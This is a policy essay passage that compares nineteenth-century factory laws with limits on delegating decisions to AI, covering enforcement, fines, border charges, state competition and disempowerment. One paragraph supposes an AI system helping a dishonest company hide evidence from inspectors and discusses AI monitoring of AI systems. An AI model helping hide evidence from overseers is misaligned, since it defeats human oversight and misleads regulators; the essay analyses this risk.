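Mill owners needed workers even when they treated them badly. A strike stopped the machines, and organized workers could sometimes punish an employer when a magistrate would not. Kulveit and colleagues expect unions to lose this leverage once employers can use AI instead of workers. They make a similar argument about states. Soldiers and police officers can refuse to fire on a crowd, which gives a government some reason not to order it, and automated forces would weaken that reason.

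Delegation may weaken the people who would have to enforce a limit on it. British workers could fail in 1833 and try again in 1847, when mill owners still needed them just as much. If a dispatchers' union waits until software handles nine-tenths of the dispatching, its strike may hardly delay deliveries. The best time to bargain would therefore be early, even though the harm is still speculative then and few people feel strongly about it.

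A limit is still possible. When most workers had no vote and unions were weak, Parliament passed the main factory laws because landowners, reformers and some mill owners also wanted them. People who lose their jobs also keep their votes, so even without economic leverage they could elect a government that limits delegation, provided that the government can make companies and its own agencies obey.

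### A bigger gain, harder to detect

The gain from cheating on a labor standard had natural limits. An extra hour of illegal work produced only an hour's worth of cloth, and a match manufacturer who kept using white phosphorus saved at most a quarter of a cent per box. The gain from delegating to AI may keep growing as the systems improve. *The AI Layoff Trap* finds that when AI also produces more per task, each firm has a further reason to automate, because it can take customers from its rivals. These gains cancel out once every firm automates.

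In the cotton town, where a cheating mill gained 2 and inspectors caught one cheat in ten, the fine had to exceed 20 to deter cheating. If the gain were 20, the fine would have to exceed 200, but the mill would earn only 28 and would go bankrupt long before paying it. A fine that the mill could pay out of its profits would deter cheating only if inspectors caught more than seven cheats in ten. The government could instead close the mill or stop its sales, as American courts can do with hot goods, but judges do not always agree to such drastic penalties.

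Catching seven in ten would be difficult, because outsiders can't see or hear delegation as they can a factory running at night. A manager who gradually stops questioning the software's advice may not notice the change. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and how much money the systems spend without supervision. Someone would first have to determine whether a person or an AI made each decision. If the rule only requires a person's approval, companies can appoint someone who approves everything.

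Software is easier to inspect in one respect, because it can keep detailed records. A log could show what the system recommended, how long the reviewer looked at it and how often the reviewer disagreed. Factory inspectors had to rely on reluctant witnesses to prove an offence. But the company would control the logs and might show outsiders only the ones that suited it, as with Greg's ledgers.

### No customs post

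The match convention protected manufacturers in its member states by banning imports of poisonous matches. But a company can buy AI services from a data center abroad without anything passing through customs. Its government could instead regulate the company as a buyer, which might be enough where the company's main rivals are domestic and must follow the same rule.

A domestic limit on delegation would not be enough where a foreign rival delegates freely and exports the result. Suppose a foreign manufacturer lets AI systems run its purchasing, pricing and production, and sells a cheaper kettle. The kettle looks like any other, so a ban or tariff would have to depend on how the manufacturer made its decisions. *The AI Layoff Trap* warns that a tax on automation in one country could push automation abroad, and suggests charges at the border like those some governments have proposed for carbon.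 Customs officials already struggle to find out who picked the cotton in a shirt, and it would be harder still for them to find out whether a person or an AI system set the price of a kettle.

### When governments are competitors too

Parliament could regulate cotton mills from outside the competition because it did not own any. Governments that limit AI in their own armies and ministries would be limiting themselves, and no higher authority could fine them for breaking the rules. Kulveit and colleagues argue that countries that rely on people for defense and economic planning may fall behind those that rely on AI. France relaxed its 40-hour week in 1938 largely to rearm against Germany. The US Department of War now tells its commanders that moving too slowly is the greater risk.

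A state that stays outside an agreement on AI might also become richer and better armed over time than the states that join. Kulveit and colleagues describe a world where the most powerful economies belong to the countries whose people have the least influence. By contrast, Japanese match exporters lost a market whenever another customer country joined the convention.

CNA's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026) reports Anthropic's view that a real pause would need several companies in several countries, especially the United States and China, to stop together under rules that everyone could verify. Amodei nevertheless considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, replies that making the risk very small would take years of slower progress. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining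 Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If both estimates are right, a purely American agreement could not last long enough to make the risk very small without the United States losing its lead.

### Half a century of corrections

Parliament took 48 years to get from the first factory Act to the fixed working day. It passed laws that provided for no inspectors, then laws that owners evaded by using relays of workers, and corrected them one at a time. Parliament could work this slowly because the basic problem stayed the same. A twelve-hour day meant the same thing in 1850 as in 1802, even though the machines had improved.

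A rule about AI could be out of date within months, as Anthropic found with its biological studies. Kulveit and colleagues add that people may lose the means to correct a mistake while still trying to understand it. But most firms change how they work more slowly than developers release new models. An agreement about who may approve a loan or dismiss an employee might therefore last longer than one that depends on what the newest model can do.

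### Rules that make people more expensive

Labor standards can themselves encourage delegation to AI. Kulveit and colleagues point out that employers who hire people must pay social security contributions and follow minimum wage and safety rules, while few comparable costs apply to AI systems.

A labor standard that makes human work more expensive could encourage automation. In an example from *The AI Layoff Trap*, automating a task saves a firm 1 but loses 3 in sales across the market, so it pays only if at least four firms split the loss. Suppose a new safety rule adds 1 to the cost of each human task without raising the worker's pay. The saving doubles to 2, and automation pays even with two firms. When Parliament shortened the working day, by contrast, mill owners had no machine that could replace their whole workforce.

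A rule meant to keep people in control can encourage delegation if it applies only when people are present. Hesse's Sunday trading law lets a fully automated shop stay open longer than a staffed bakery. A legislature could avoid this by placing the burden on delegation, for example by taxing automated decisions or requiring that they be explained. It could also reduce the taxes employers pay on wages.

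### Fewer factories to inspect

Agreements about AI would be easier to enforce than factory laws in some respects. After 1833, each of Britain's four factory inspectors had hundreds of mills to cover. Williams and Freund count only 12 companies, including Anthropic, that have safety frameworks for advanced AI. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the advanced chips these developers use, and only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines needed to make them. A government that controlled access to the chips could put pressure on a developer without visiting it.

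Amodei also wants the law to give outside evaluators the kind of access to AI companies that employees have. This would be a big improvement on 1833, when the inspectors' assistants could not enter the manufacturing rooms.

These advantages apply mainly to building AI. Thousands of firms could delegate decisions to the same few models, and some developers publish models that anyone can download and run. Governments could still ask the large developers to build limits into their products, such as requiring a person to confirm before a system dismisses an employee. That would deal with careless delegation, but a determined firm could switch to a model without the limit.

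Well-aligned AI might also make agreements easier to negotiate and check. Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI delegates that represent people's interests, and better tools for collective bargaining. Easier negotiation would not be enough in the layoff model, because firms would still profit from breaking the agreement. Easier monitoring would help more. If AI inspectors raised the chance of detection from one in ten to nine in ten, a fine just above 22 would deter a mill that gained 20 by cheating, and the mill could pay it.

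Anthropic plans to keep records of all its critical development work and have AI search them for suspicious behavior by people or AI systems. An outside inspector could use similar tools, perhaps without revealing a company's secrets to its rivals. But an AI system aligned with its operator would help a dishonest company hide evidence, just as it would help an inspector find it. People would also have to trust the inspecting system, and if they could not check its conclusions, they would be relying on AI to enforce limits on delegating to AI.

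### Is delegation worth limiting?

The comparison assumes that firms and states would be better off if they held back together, as the mill owners in the cotton town would have been. If AI systems make better decisions than people, competition may simply spread a good practice, as it did when airlines stopped carrying flight engineers. Even Kulveit and colleagues accept that a state run largely by AI might have less crime and less petty corruption. Someone who values those results more than the influence people would lose has no collective action problem.

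Others accept the danger but think that limits would sacrifice too much. Amodei has written that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is even partly right, people will die because of a delay that slows medical research. This is a stronger objection to slowing AI development than to requiring human judgment in hiring or the use of force, where the benefits of speed are usually smaller, though they might be large for an army under attack.

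In the layoff model, if displaced workers move to better-paid jobs, their spending rises and firms automate too little, so the right policy is to subsidize automation. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas note that building data centers is already creating some well-paid work. But workers displaced in the past have usually suffered large and lasting losses of earnings, so a move to better-paid jobs is less likely without government help.

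Current figures on business use do not measure how much control people have given up. *The AI Layoff Trap* cites reports that technology companies laid off more than 100,000 workers in 2025 and named AI as a main reason in over half the cases, although employers may prefer to blame AI rather than weak sales. Anthropic has announced that the accounting firm KPMG will give all of its more than 276,000 employees access to Claude. An accountant who asks Claude to check a spreadsheet delegates very little compared with a five-person shop that lets an AI system set all its prices, but the shop would add only five people to a count of workers with access to AI.
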